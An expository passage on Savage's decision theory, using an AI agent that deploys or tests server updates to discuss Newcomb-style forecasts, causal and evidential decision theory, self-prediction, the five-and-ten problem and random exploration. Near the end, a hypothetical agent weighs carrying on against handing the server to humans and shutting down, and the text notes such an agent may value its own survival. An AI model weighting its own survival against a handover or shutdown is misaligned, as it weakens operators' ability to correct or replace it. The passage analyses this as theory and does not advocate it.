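In the first version of the example, the operator watches what the agent does and then decides whether to grant or refuse. The grant depends causally on the act, so "grant" and "refuse" are bad choices for the states. We can fix this by making each state a rule for how the operator responds to acts. The agent's act then determines what the operator does, but not which rule the operator follows.

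| Act | Grants only if the agent tests (0.8) | Always grants (0.1) | Never grants (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Test first | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |

Each state now has one probability for both rows, and Savage's formula gives the right totals. For testing, the sum is 0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. Deploying no longer dominates, because it is worse by 6 in the first column.

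A fourth possible rule is to grant compute only if the agent deploys. The table gives it probability 0, but the original figures of 0.9 and 0.1 don't require this. If the fourth rule has probability 0.01, the other three can have probabilities 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09, and the expected utilities are still 2.8 and 7.2. The agent therefore has to form opinions about the operator that make no difference to this decision.

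These states are functions from acts to consequences, like those that Karni and Vierø used to let an agent add to its list. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, recommends them in general and uses them to rebuild Savage's omelet example. Breaking the egg into the bowl may show that it is good or rotten, and so may breaking it into the saucer, so there are four states. In two of them, the egg would appear good in one container and rotten in the other. Savage's table omits these two states because whoever drew it up had already decided that inspection never errs. In Karni's version, the cook decides this himself by treating the two states as null or not.

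The drawback, as Karni points out, is that nobody can ever observe a whole state. A patient who has surgery at one hospital can't find out how the same surgery would have gone at another. If the server's agent tests and receives the grant, it can rule out "never grants", but it still can't tell whether the operator always grants compute or does so only for testing. It should now give these rules probabilities of 1/9 and 8/9. Nobody could settle a bet between them from this one decision, which matters for any method of inferring the agent's beliefs from its bets. If the operator keeps to the same rule, the agent could learn more by deploying the next update and seeing whether it receives compute.

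### An operator who acts on a forecast

In the second version, the operator decided yesterday whether to grant the compute. He used a forecast of what the agent would do, which is right 90% of the time whichever act the agent chooses. He granted the compute if the forecast was that the agent would test. The agent doesn't know what he decided.

The agent's act today cannot change yesterday's decision, so no rule can make the grant depend on that act. This leaves only "always" and "never", which are the two columns of the original table, and deploying is therefore again better by 2 in each. Describing the states as rules makes them causally independent of the act, but they still depend on it evidentially, because the probability of "always" is 0.9 given that the agent tests and 0.1 given that it deploys.

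This is a form of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first described in print in 1969. A person can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, but people who take only the closed box usually leave with the million.

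Two theories of rational choice give different answers here. Causal decision theory weights the consequences of an act by how likely the act is to bring them about. Let r be the agent's overall probability that the operator has granted the compute. Deploying has expected utility 2 + 8r and testing has 8r, so on this theory the agent should deploy. The value of r depends on the agent's probability that it will test, but deploying is better by 2 whatever the value of r.

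Evidential decision theory weights each consequence by its probability given the act. This gives 2.8 for deploying and 7.2 for testing, so by this theory the agent should test. Testing scores higher whenever the forecast is right more than 62.5% of the time. Richard Jeffrey's theory is the standard version, and Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, considers it an improvement on Savage's because it applies when states and acts are probabilistically dependent.

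Savage's formula can give either answer, depending on the choice of states. Suppose the states are "the forecast was right" and "the forecast was wrong".

| Act | Forecast right (0.9) | Forecast wrong (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Test first | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |

These states are evidentially independent of the act, since the forecast is equally accurate for both acts, but they depend causally on what the agent does. If the forecast was that the agent would test, testing would make it right and deploying would make it wrong.

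This helps to explain a disagreement about whether Savage's theory is causal. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, calls it the leading example of a causal decision theory because it requires states whose probabilities are independent of actions. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues say that it relies only on associative information (correlations). The postulates mention neither causes nor correlations. Broome's reading is correct if the user of the theory insists on causally independent states, but P1 to P7 do not require this.

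### Whether to deploy or test

The case for deploying is that the operator has already decided. If he granted the compute, the agent gets 10 by deploying and 8 by testing. If he refused, it gets 2 by deploying and 0 by testing. Anyone who knew his decision and wanted the agent to do well would advise it to deploy either way. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. The operator decided yesterday, so his decision would be the same whether the agent deployed or tested.

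The argument for testing is that agents that test do better on average. Suppose a thousand agents test and a thousand deploy, all facing operators like this one. About 900 of the agents that test have the extra compute, compared with about 100 of those that deploy. The agents that test average 7.2 and those that deploy average 2.8, and an agent that knows these figures has no obvious reason to expect to be an exception.

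A causal decision theorist can reply that the operators favored agents they expected to test, and that each agent that tested would have received 2 more if it had deployed. This is true of each agent in the situation it faces. But if forecasters are good, an agent that reliably follows the causal theorist's advice will seldom be in the better situation.

Evidential decision theory looks worse in cases like the doctor's, where it seems to advise a sick person to stay at home. Its defenders can answer that once a patient takes his symptoms into account, he learns nothing more about his health from his decision to see a doctor. This answer may not work for the server's agent, because the operator may base the forecast on features of the agent's code that the agent can't inspect.

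Broome sides with the causal theory about decisions and thinks that evidential reasoning confuses evidence with cause. But he defends the evidential numbers as measures of how good it would be for something to be true. On this view, the owner should be pleased to learn that the agent will test, because this is a sign that the compute is there. It would still be a mistake for the agent to test in order to produce that sign.

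Such correlations can arise without a mysterious predictor. In one of Broome's examples, a government must decide whether to expand the money supply, and the public has probably predicted what it will do. If the public expects no expansion, expanding the supply raises employment, and holding it steady changes nothing. If the public expects expansion, expanding the supply brings inflation, and holding it steady brings a depression. Expanding is better in each case, but a government that expands will probably get inflation. Broome notes that this problem has exactly the same form as Newcomb's problem.

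### Which states causal decision theorists use

A causal decision theorist needs a way to exclude states like "the forecast was right". According to Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gibbard and Harper did this by assigning probabilities to statements about what would happen if the agent performed each act. The value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) V(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, V(O) is the value of an outcome, and A □→ O means "if the agent did A, O would result". When the operator responds to the act, the probability that testing would result in a grant is 0.9. When he has already decided, it is r, and so is the probability that deploying would result in a grant. The same formula therefore recommends testing in the first version and deploying in the second.

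The formula works only if there is always a fact about what would result from each act. In Gallow's example, you can pay $100 for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose that, if you don't buy the ticket, there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then neither "if I bought it, I would lose $99" nor "if I bought it, I would lose $100" is true. Both have probability 0, so the formula gives the purchase a value of 0, as if buying the ticket cost nothing.

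The philosopher David Lewis avoided this problem in *Causal decision theory* (1981). His states are dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. As Gallow explains, a hypothesis can give the chance of each outcome under each act and need not name a single outcome. If K stands for a dependency hypothesis, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K) V(A and K).

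Suppose the operator decides by a random draw, with a 0.9 chance of a grant if the agent tests and a 0.1 chance if it deploys. Lewis treats this as a single state, so an agent that is certain of it has a table with one column, with values of 7.2 for testing and 2.8 for deploying. These values are averages over the possible outcomes, whereas Savage wanted each state to determine the consequence of each act. There are also infinitely many dependency hypotheses if the chances can be any numbers between 0 and 1.

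Brian Skyrms proposed states that may be easier for a designer to write down. Each state describes the facts that affect the results of the agent's acts but that the agent can't influence when it decides. For the server, these facts might include the operator's written policy, how much spare compute he has, and any forecast he has already received. Gallow shows that Skyrms's states and Lewis's give the same expected utilities under certain conditions. One condition is that each state, together with an act, determines the chance of every outcome.

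These formulas start with probabilities and values. Joyce (1999) reports that Gibbard used Savage's theorem to derive a causal theory from preferences, and he considers the result important but not ideal. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues offer a causal version of the theorem for an agent that doesn't know how its environment works. The agent assigns probabilities to causal models, calculates what each act would lead to under each model, and averages the results.

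The server's agent can average in the same way if it doesn't know when the operator decides. Let x be the agent's probability that he decides after seeing the act. If he does, testing is better by 7.2 − 2.8 = 4.4; otherwise deploying is better by 2. A causal decision theorist should therefore test if 4.4x > 2(1 − x), that is, if x is above about 0.31, so the agent doesn't need to estimate r.

### Agents that others can copy or predict

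A program is easier to forecast than a person because someone with the code can run it in advance. The agent may also have to deal with copies of itself. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate, with the payoffs from Broome's story about twins. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 7. Refusing to cooperate is better whatever the other copy does. But if the copies are exact and deterministic and receive the same inputs, they will make the same choice, so they can only get 5 each or 1 each.

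Two copies of an agent make correlated choices, though neither copy causes the other's choice. It seems odd to call this correlation mere evidence, since one program produces both choices. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as completely under its "logical control", and that this control drops sharply for programs that are only similar. They ask how this would work, and they have no formal account of how similar two programs must be. Under this idea, the other copy's choice can't be a state in Savage's theory, even though it is causally independent of the act.

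An agent can't necessarily learn the right answer by trial and error. Suppose the server's agent usually tests but deploys at random once in a hundred updates, to see what happens. The operator can forecast its usual behavior but not the exceptions, so he grants the compute 90% of the time whether the agent tests or deploys. The agent averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 when it deploys and 7.2 when it tests, so it switches to usually deploying. Once the operator expects this, he grants the compute only 10% of the time. The agent now averages 2.8 when it deploys and 0.8 when it randomly tests, so it never switches back.

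Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with an applicant for a security guard job, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might gain from a single random theft, because the interviewer can't predict it, but an applicant with a settled habit of stealing wouldn't be hired.

A designer who programs the agent before the operator makes his forecast is in a better position, because the choice of program causally affects the forecast. Causal and evidential decision theory therefore agree that the designer should build an agent that tests. In Savage's terms, the acts are now whole programs, and the states are the operator's rules for responding to programs. This is the same as the first version of the example, except that the decision is made earlier.

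Updateless decision theory tells the agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card costs 25 cents. An agent that decides only after seeing a low card would show it, because it would ignore the loss when the card is high.

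According to Demski and Garrabrant, however, updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Savage's "look before you leap" has the same limitation.

### The number of states

When each state specifies what every act would lead to, the number of states grows quickly. With n acts and m consequences there are mⁿ states, which is why three acts and four consequences gave 64. Karni traces this construction to Peter Fishburn's 1970 book on utility theory. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, finds it in a 1976 working paper by Gibbard and Harper.

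Savage's theorem requires preferences over all acts, meaning every function from states to outcomes. With 64 states and four outcomes, there are 4⁶⁴ such functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and only three of them represent the original acts. The rest are new acts, and the 64 states don't specify what would happen if the agent performed them. States that did would have to give an outcome for each of the 4⁶⁴ acts, which would increase the number of states to 4 raised to the power 4⁶⁴. Those states would in turn allow more new acts, so the expansion never ends.

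Most of the new functions also assign some state a consequence that the state rules out. The compute example has two acts and four consequences, which gives sixteen states. Twelve of these are impossible, because deploying can lead only to the outcomes worth 10 or 2, and testing only to those worth 8 or 0. The remaining four states are the operator's possible rules, and there are 4⁴ = 256 functions from them to the consequences. One of these functions assigns the outcome worth 10, which includes a grant, to the state in which the operator never grants anything.

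Schipper calls such functions incoherent. A coherent function assigns to each state a consequence that some available act would produce there. Each state allows two consequences, one for deploying and one for testing, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 functions are coherent. Most of these, such as "deploy if the operator always grants compute, and otherwise test", still require information about the operator that the agent doesn't have. Karni quotes the economist Itzhak Gilboa's objection that choices among all the functions, coherent or not, are unobservable even in principle. Schipper thinks this goes too far, since someone could at least offer the coherent ones as contracts.

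More states also make the theory harder to test. Schipper shows this with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on green, but also prefer betting on "green or blue" to betting on "red or blue". This violates P2, because the second pair of bets only adds the same payout on blue to each bet in the first.

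With four bets and two possible payoffs, however, there are 2⁴ = 16 states that specify which bets would pay. Someone who slightly distrusts the experimenter may give a small probability to a state in which the bets on red and on "green or blue" both pay and the other two don't. In Schipper's example, the expected values are then about $34 for red, $33 for green, $66 for "red or blue" and $67 for "green or blue", so the person's choices agree with Savage's theory. Similarly, an AI agent that appears to violate P2 may be using states that its engineer left out.

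A designer can often reduce the number of states by assuming something about the environment. Suppose the agent can choose among 20 deployment plans and the operator may grant or refuse compute for each. If each state is a rule that gives the operator's response to every plan, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. If the designer can rank the plans by risk and assume that the operator approves every plan below some level of risk and refuses the rest, there are only 21. But an operator who also cares about cost may approve a risky plan and refuse a safer one, and then the true state is not among the 21.

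## Deciding whether the agent assigns probabilities to its own acts

When an operator acts on a forecast of what the agent will do, the agent needs some idea of how likely it is to test before it can estimate whether it has the extra compute. Savage's theory doesn't provide that probability. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect, and the answer matters more for a program that can read its own code than for a person.

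### "I will deploy" is not an event

Savage's P is defined only on events, which in the update example are sets of whole columns of the table. "I will deploy" is a row, so it has no probability. "The server crashes" has no probability either, because it is the single cell for deploying a faulty update.

*Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* (Elliott 2017) shows that Savage's theorem would leave the agent's own acts without probabilities even if we dropped act-state independence. Events are sets of states, so a proposition is not an event if any state is compatible with both its truth and its falsity. Without act-state independence, some states could settle what the agent does, but "I will deploy" would still not be an event as long as one state left that choice open. If every state settled the choice, each would allow only one act, and the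 agent would have no alternatives to compare within any state. The same gap therefore appears in any useful theorem that treats acts as functions from states to consequences, including those for most proposed alternatives to expected utility theory.

The agent's preferences don't determine d, its probability that it will deploy. Its probability of a crash is 0.2d, but whatever d is, deploying has expected utility 4, testing has 6.6, and the agent ranks all sixteen acts in the same order. The preferences would even fit an agent that gave probability 0.9 to deploying and 0.9 to testing, which breaks the rules of probability. So before the agent decides, its owner can't use Savage's theorem to find the chance of a crash.

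Some philosophers count this as a point in Savage's favor. They hold that someone deciding between acts does not, or should not, assign probabilities to those acts. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn defended it in 1977 and thought almost anyone would find it absurd to assign subjective probabilities to things under their own control. Hájek rejects the view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, where he also names Itzhak Gilboa and Huw Price among its defenders.

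### Bets on one's own acts

The best-known argument for the view concerns bets. If the agent will pay up to 20 for a bet that pays 100 if the update is faulty, its probability for a fault is 0.2. If the bet pays 10 instead, the agent will pay up to 2, which gives the same ratio. The bet is also worth the same to the agent whether it deploys the update or tests it.

A bet on deploying, by contrast, can change which act is best. Suppose the bet costs 6 and pays 9 if the agent deploys, measured in the same units as the utilities in the table. The net gain of 3 raises the value of deploying from 4 to 7, which is more than the 6.6 for testing, so the agent should take the bet and deploy. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 raises the value of deploying by only 2, to 6, so the agent should refuse it and test. The price is two-thirds of the payout in both cases, so the agent's probability for deploying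 can't explain why it accepts one bet and refuses the other.

The conflict can be much larger. The agent should pay 97 for a bet that pays 100 if it deploys, but refuse to pay 1 for one that pays 3. If the bets were on an ordinary event, the first choice would imply a probability of at least 0.97 and the second at most 1/3. But the agent controls whether it deploys, so its choice depends only on whether the net gain exceeds 2.6, the amount by which testing is better than deploying. The bets therefore measure the incentive it needs to deploy, not how likely it thinks it is to deploy.

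Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs this argument from a short passage by Spohn and finds that it tacitly assumes the agent is certain it will deploy if it takes the bet. Suppose the agent sees a 1% chance that it will pay the 97 and then test anyway. Taking the bet is now worth 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × (6.6 − 97), or about 6.03, so the agent should refuse. Its choice of bets therefore depends on a probability for its own act. An agent certain of its own rationality would have no such doubt, but it would then assign probabilities of 1 and 0 to its acts, which Spohn can't allow.

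Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that there is no room for doubt, because the agent chooses the bet and the act together. It has four options, since it can take or refuse the bet and can deploy or test. If the bet pays 10 when the agent tests, then at any price up to 10, taking the bet and testing is at least as good as refusing it and testing. The agent's fair price is therefore the full 10, which would mean that it is certain to test. Levi also holds that an act is not a real option for someone who is certain not to perform it. Testing would then be the agent's only option, and a theory that told it to choose the best of its options would rule nothing out. To avoid this result, Levi rejects probabilities for one's own acts. He thinks they would be useless in deliberation, though he does not call them incoherent and accepts that an agent could have them.

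Rabinowicz accepts that betting rates can't measure the probabilities an agent assigns to its own acts, because offering a bet on an act changes how likely the agent is to do it. He concludes that a probability is not always a betting rate. That seems better than concluding that the agent has no such probabilities, since a quantity can exist even if measuring it changes it, as when a thermometer warms the water it is measuring.

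He also describes an arrangement that would in principle reveal the probability. The agent agrees to a price and a payout without any idea whether it will have to buy or sell the bet. Suppose its probability for deploying is 0.3 and the bet pays 10 if it deploys. At a price of 4, buying has an expected value of 3 − 4 = −1 and selling has one of 1. At a price of 2, these values are reversed. Both are zero only at a price of 3, so an agent that judges the arrangement by its worse side will accept only that price. But if the agent has any reason to expect one side rather than the other, the arrangement gives it an incentive again. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare.

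### Predicting an act while choosing it

Defenders of Levi's slogan usually allow an agent to assign probabilities to its past and future acts, but not to the act it is currently deciding on. Elliott objects that probabilities would then have to disappear and come back. Suppose the server's agent has tested 95 of its last 100 updates. In the morning, it assigns a probability of about 0.95 to testing the update due that afternoon. It has no such probability while it is deciding, and then has one close to 1 once it has decided. Its records stay the same throughout, and Bayesian learning can revise a probability but can't delete one and later restore it.

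Spohn also argues that a deliberator has no use for probabilities for its own acts, so there is no reason to attribute them to it. Elliott replies that something can exist without having a role in choice. Savage's theory doesn't use a cook's desire for the sixth egg to be good, because the cook can't affect whether it is, but the cook may still have that desire.

If an agent can't assign probabilities to its own acts, it also can't assign them to some other events. In the earlier example, the operator decided yesterday, using a forecast that is right 90% of the time. If t is the agent's probability that it will test, its probability that it has the compute is 0.1 + 0.8t. An agent that assigns 0.74 to having the compute is therefore committed to t = 0.8. If it can't have a value for t, it can't have a probability for the operator's decision either, even though the operator has already decided.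 Levi accepts the consequences and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that temporary gaps in an agent's probabilities are harmless. A car's navigation system has no route while it recalculates. A detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it may have no settled probability while she thinks over new evidence. They also imagine two machines that choose at random. One tosses an internal coin, and can assign a probability of 50% to each result while the coin is in the air. The other unplugs its processor and tosses that, so it can't consider any evidence until the toss is over.

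On this account, whether the server's agent has a gap depends partly on how its designers built it. One process could compare the acts while another estimated from the logs which act the agent would choose. Liu and Price would say the second process is not part of the agent in the relevant sense, because it is not responsible for the choice. They think responsible agents have a gap for a deeper reason. A hotel guest who is asked whether he will have toast normally learns the answer by deciding whether to have it, rather than by studying his own habits.

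Rabinowicz suggests that a deliberator can also use these probabilities to save time, by giving little thought to an unattractive act that it is unlikely to choose. James Joyce goes further and thinks that beliefs about one's own decisions help to cause one's acts. As a person comes to see an act as better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and this confidence helps bring about the decision. But Joyce agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning, because the probability of an act should not affect the calculation of any act's value.

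Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the dispute is largely about words, because what Joyce calls a belief about one's decision is what Frank Ramsey would have called an intention. It is also sometimes unclear who is on which side. Elliott lists Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* as a defense of Levi's slogan, while Liu and Price list it as a criticism.

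### Partial and complete models

If agents do have beliefs about their own acts, Savage's P can't describe everything they believe. Elliott distinguishes two ways to read P. As a complete model, P covers all the agent's beliefs, so the agent has beliefs only about things to which P assigns a number. As a partial model, P describes the agent's beliefs about events, and the agent may have other beliefs as well.

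The distinction matters because philosophers have used Savage's theorem to argue that a rational agent's beliefs must obey the laws of probability, and that argument needs the complete reading. The agent that gives probability 0.9 to deploying and 0.9 to testing can satisfy every postulate, and its beliefs about the update are coherent, even though its beliefs as a whole are incoherent.

The partial reading suits an embedded agent better, since its own acts are among the facts about its world. But Elliott doubts that preferences alone can determine even the beliefs that P covers. An observer needs other information, such as the evidence the agent has received, to find out what the agent believes about its acts. That information would probably also bear on the agent's beliefs about the states, so it would be odd to ignore it there. Jeffrey's theory would close the original gap, since it assigns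 probabilities to acts as well as states. But Elliott thinks it would create other problems, because the preferences it relies on are harder to infer from behavior.

### A program that can read its own code

People predict their own choices from memory and habit, and usually remain somewhat unsure. A program may have access to its source code. If it is deterministic and also knows its inputs, its code and inputs logically determine what it will do. Savage's ideal agent is certain of everything that can be proved, so any probabilities it assigned to its own acts would be 0 or 1. According to *Embedded Agency*, realistic agents that are not logically omniscient may run into the same problem.

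*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about it and if it never chooses at random. An agent that learns of a prediction could make it false by doing the opposite, like the road builders who see the map. But the server's agent is not trying to defy predictions, and it could well discover that it is going to test.

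Levi's view implies that once a program predicts it will test, deploying is no longer an option. This is awkward for a program whose code compares the values of deploying and testing. That prediction depends on the comparison, so the program needs a value for deploying even though it will not deploy.

It is not obvious where that value should come from. The usual definition of the probability of a crash given that the agent deploys is

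P(crash | deploy) = P(crash and deploy) / P(deploy).

If the agent is certain that it will test, this is 0/0, which is undefined, so a theory that calculates an act's value from such conditional probabilities can't assign a value to deploying. Ramsey thought that a person could have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having one in the act itself. If we take conditional probabilities as basic, we no longer have to divide by zero, but we still need a way to choose them.

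Savage's formula avoids the division, so deploying is worth 4 however unlikely the agent is to deploy. But someone must first fill in the table, including the entries for deploying, even if the agent will never deploy. A designer can do this from outside, but an agent that has to work out the entries from a description of the world, including its own code, can get them badly wrong.

### The five-and-ten problem

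An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten. *Embedded Agency* describes a simple agent that takes the five, although it has perfect information and makes no mistake in logic.

The agent and its world are both short programs, and the agent knows the code of both. The world program pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent searches a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes 5 it gets x, and if it takes 10 it gets y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes 5, although one would expect it never to find one.

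This follows from a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove.

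Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it gets, and let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false, whether or not Y is true.

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent will find a proof of it, given enough time.
2. According to P, taking 5 leads to 5 and taking 10 leads to 0. The agent's code therefore makes it take 5.
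3. The world program pays out 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of P is also true.
5. It follows that if P is provable, P is true.
6. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, because it has the code of both programs. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes 5.

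Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. P is true, but its second half is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, so the agent can't learn from P what it would get by taking the ten. This is close to the bad reasoning that Joyce warns against, because the agent uses a fact about what it will do to calculate what an act is worth.

Searching longer doesn't help, because the spurious proof exists, but the order of the search matters. Suppose the agent looks for short proofs first, accepts the first one that gives a payoff for each act, and takes the act with the higher payoff. It will take the ten, because it is very easy to prove that taking 10 leads to 10. But if the world program is replaced with one that always pays the same amounts and is much harder to analyze, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.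 The effects of deploying an update on a real server are also hard to analyze.

A little uncertainty about the agent's own act doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the update has a 0.05 probability of being faulty, so that deploying is worth 8.5 and testing is worth 6.9. The agent nevertheless always tests, and knows that only a one-in-a-million memory fault could make it deploy. The probability of a crash given that it deploys is now well defined. But the agent deploys only when its memory is faulty, and a machine with faulty memory may well crash. The agent therefore concludes that deploying is terrible, keeps testing, and never collects evidence to the contrary. *Embedded Agency* makes this point with an agent that always takes the left path because it believes that only a damaged circuit could make it go right.

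### Acting at random now and then

A standard remedy is to make the agent occasionally choose an act at random. Researchers call this epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is the small probability of a random choice. Every act then has a probability above zero, so the conditional probabilities are defined, and the agent sees what its acts lead to when its memory is working properly.

For example, suppose the agent deploys one update in a hundred at random. After 10,000 updates that each have a 0.05 probability of a fault, it will have deployed about 100, of which about 95 were sound. Its average from deploying will be close to 8.5, compared with 6.9 from testing, so it will learn to deploy.

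This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. So a random number generator doesn't help if the agent can read the generator's settings and work out the next number.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure which act it will take should take a different one. A strict version of this rule also blocks the spurious proof. If P were provable, the agent could prove that it will not take the ten, since taking it would yield both 10 and 0, which is impossible. Under the rule, the agent would respond to this proof by taking the ten, and P would be false. So if the proof system proves only true sentences, it can't prove P.

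Random acts can be harmful. In the original update example, deploying is worse than testing by 2.6 on average, so exploring once in a hundred updates adds an average loss of only 0.026 per update. But over 10,000 updates, it leads to about 100 untested deployments, about 20 of which will crash the server. Exploration is also slow to reveal rare dangers. If one deployment in a thousand erases the agent, an agent that deploys only when it explores will go through about 100,000 updates, on average, before it is erased, and it will then be unable to learn from what happened.

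An agent that explores can also reach the wrong answer when others respond to its habits. When the operator could forecast the agent's usual choice but not its random exceptions, deploying looked better in those exceptions than it was as a regular policy.

A person who hears about the five-and-ten problem needs no experiments, because she can imagine a different agent in the same situation and see that it would get ten dollars. *Embedded Agency* points out that she must already have divided the world into the agent and everything else to do this, and that division is most of the difficulty. Savage's decision table also requires it. An embedded agent that has to draw up its own table must find a way to make the division while being part of the world it is dividing.

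## Checking the acts the theorem requires

Even a correctly filled-in decision table has too few acts in its rows for Savage's proof. The proof also uses acts that nobody could perform. Some of these make little sense for an agent that might not survive, so it matters which ones the proof needs.

### Where the proof uses constant acts

Savage's proof derives probabilities first, and this step needs only two constant acts. One gives consequence a in every state, the other gives consequence b in every state, and the agent prefers the first. The agent regards event E as at least as probable as event F if it likes "a if E occurs, otherwise b" at least as much as "a if F occurs, otherwise b". P4 guarantees that any other such pair of consequences would give the same ranking of events.

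In the update example, let a be the result of deploying a sound update at once, worth 10, and let b be a crash, worth −20. Deploying now is a bet that the update is sound. To find out whether the agent thinks the update is more likely sound than faulty, we compare this bet with the opposite one, which gives b if the update is sound and a if it is faulty. The two bets are worth 4 and 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 10 = −14, so the agent prefers to bet on "sound". However, nobody can make the opposite bet, because no available act would crash the server if the update is sound and work perfectly if it is faulty.

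To derive utilities, Savage needs a constant act for every consequence, as well as gambles that nobody could offer. For example, the gamble used to assign the five-egg omelet a utility of 0.9 must give the same chance of a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten.

Savage builds these bets by what Gaifman and Liu call cutting and pasting. He assumes, without saying so, that for any acts f and g and any event E, some act agrees with f if E occurs and with g otherwise. If we cut and paste the four constant acts in the update example, we get all sixteen functions from its two states to its four consequences. With infinitely many states, the full set of acts also contains functions that no finite amount of cutting and pasting can produce, such as one that pays a different sum of money in every state. According to Molnar, Savage thought it reasonable to expect a rational agent to be able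 to compare any two acts in the full set.

### A cancelled flight and an erased agent

Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveler who can reach a nearby city by plane or by train. He chooses the plane, but at the airport he learns that the airline has cancelled the flight. If the flight had left, the consequence would have been something like "arrived by plane at six". That consequence is impossible in the state where the flight is cancelled. Savage's derivation of utilities still requires an act that has this consequence, or a consequence of exactly equal value, in both states.

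An agent that might be erased faces the same problem. Suppose an update will install on the server overnight and has a 0.1 probability of erasing the agent. The agent can carry on as usual, or hand the server over to human operators this evening and shut itself down permanently.

| Act | Update spares the agent (0.9) | Update erases the agent (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | the service runs and the agent is still running it | the service is down and the agent is gone |
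| Hand over | the service runs under human operators and the agent is gone | the service runs under human operators and the agent is gone |

The agent would describe the top left cell as "the service runs and I am still running it". Savage's method requires the agent to rank an act that has this consequence in both columns. In the second column, the agent would have to be running the service after being erased by the update.

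One way to avoid the miracle is to replace the impossible consequence with a payment of equal value. Gaifman and Liu object that Savage's theory is attractive because it can evaluate things other than money and goods, so there is little point in converting everything to money first. A payment is also useless to an agent that no longer exists, so the substitute would have to be something that can happen without the agent, such as an unusually good year for the service. If the agent values its own survival highly enough, there may be no such substitute.

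### Ranking the impossible

A defender of Savage can reply that these acts are only thought experiments. People often have preferences about things they can't bring about, and decision theorists use imaginary cases all the time. Ranking such acts may be even easier for a machine. If a designer assigns a utility to each consequence, the program can calculate the expected utility of any function from states to consequences, whether or not anyone could perform it.

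Gaifman and Liu find it unrealistic to assume that an agent can treat impossible fantasies as if they were real, though they don't object to imaginary cases and they allow an idealized agent unlimited powers of deduction. The cook can imagine the miracle that a six-egg omelet would require if the sixth egg were rotten, but he must also take it seriously and rank it alongside things that could really happen. In Savage's picnic example, the person would have to enjoy a refreshing swim with her friends while sitting on the beach with a tennis racket and watching them swim.

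A program can do the arithmetic, as the defender says. But if no available act leads to a consequence in a given state, the utility the program assigns to that consequence in that state never affects what the program does, so its behavior can't show whether the utility is right. An observer who asks the agent instead can't be sure which question it is answering. If the agent is told to imagine that it is still running after the update has erased it, it may imagine that the update spared it, and so evaluate the consequence in the first column again.

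### Making do with two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, show that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent is not indifferent between them. They keep P1 to P6 and drop the requirement of a constant act for every consequence, but their result covers only simple acts, which have finitely many possible consequences.

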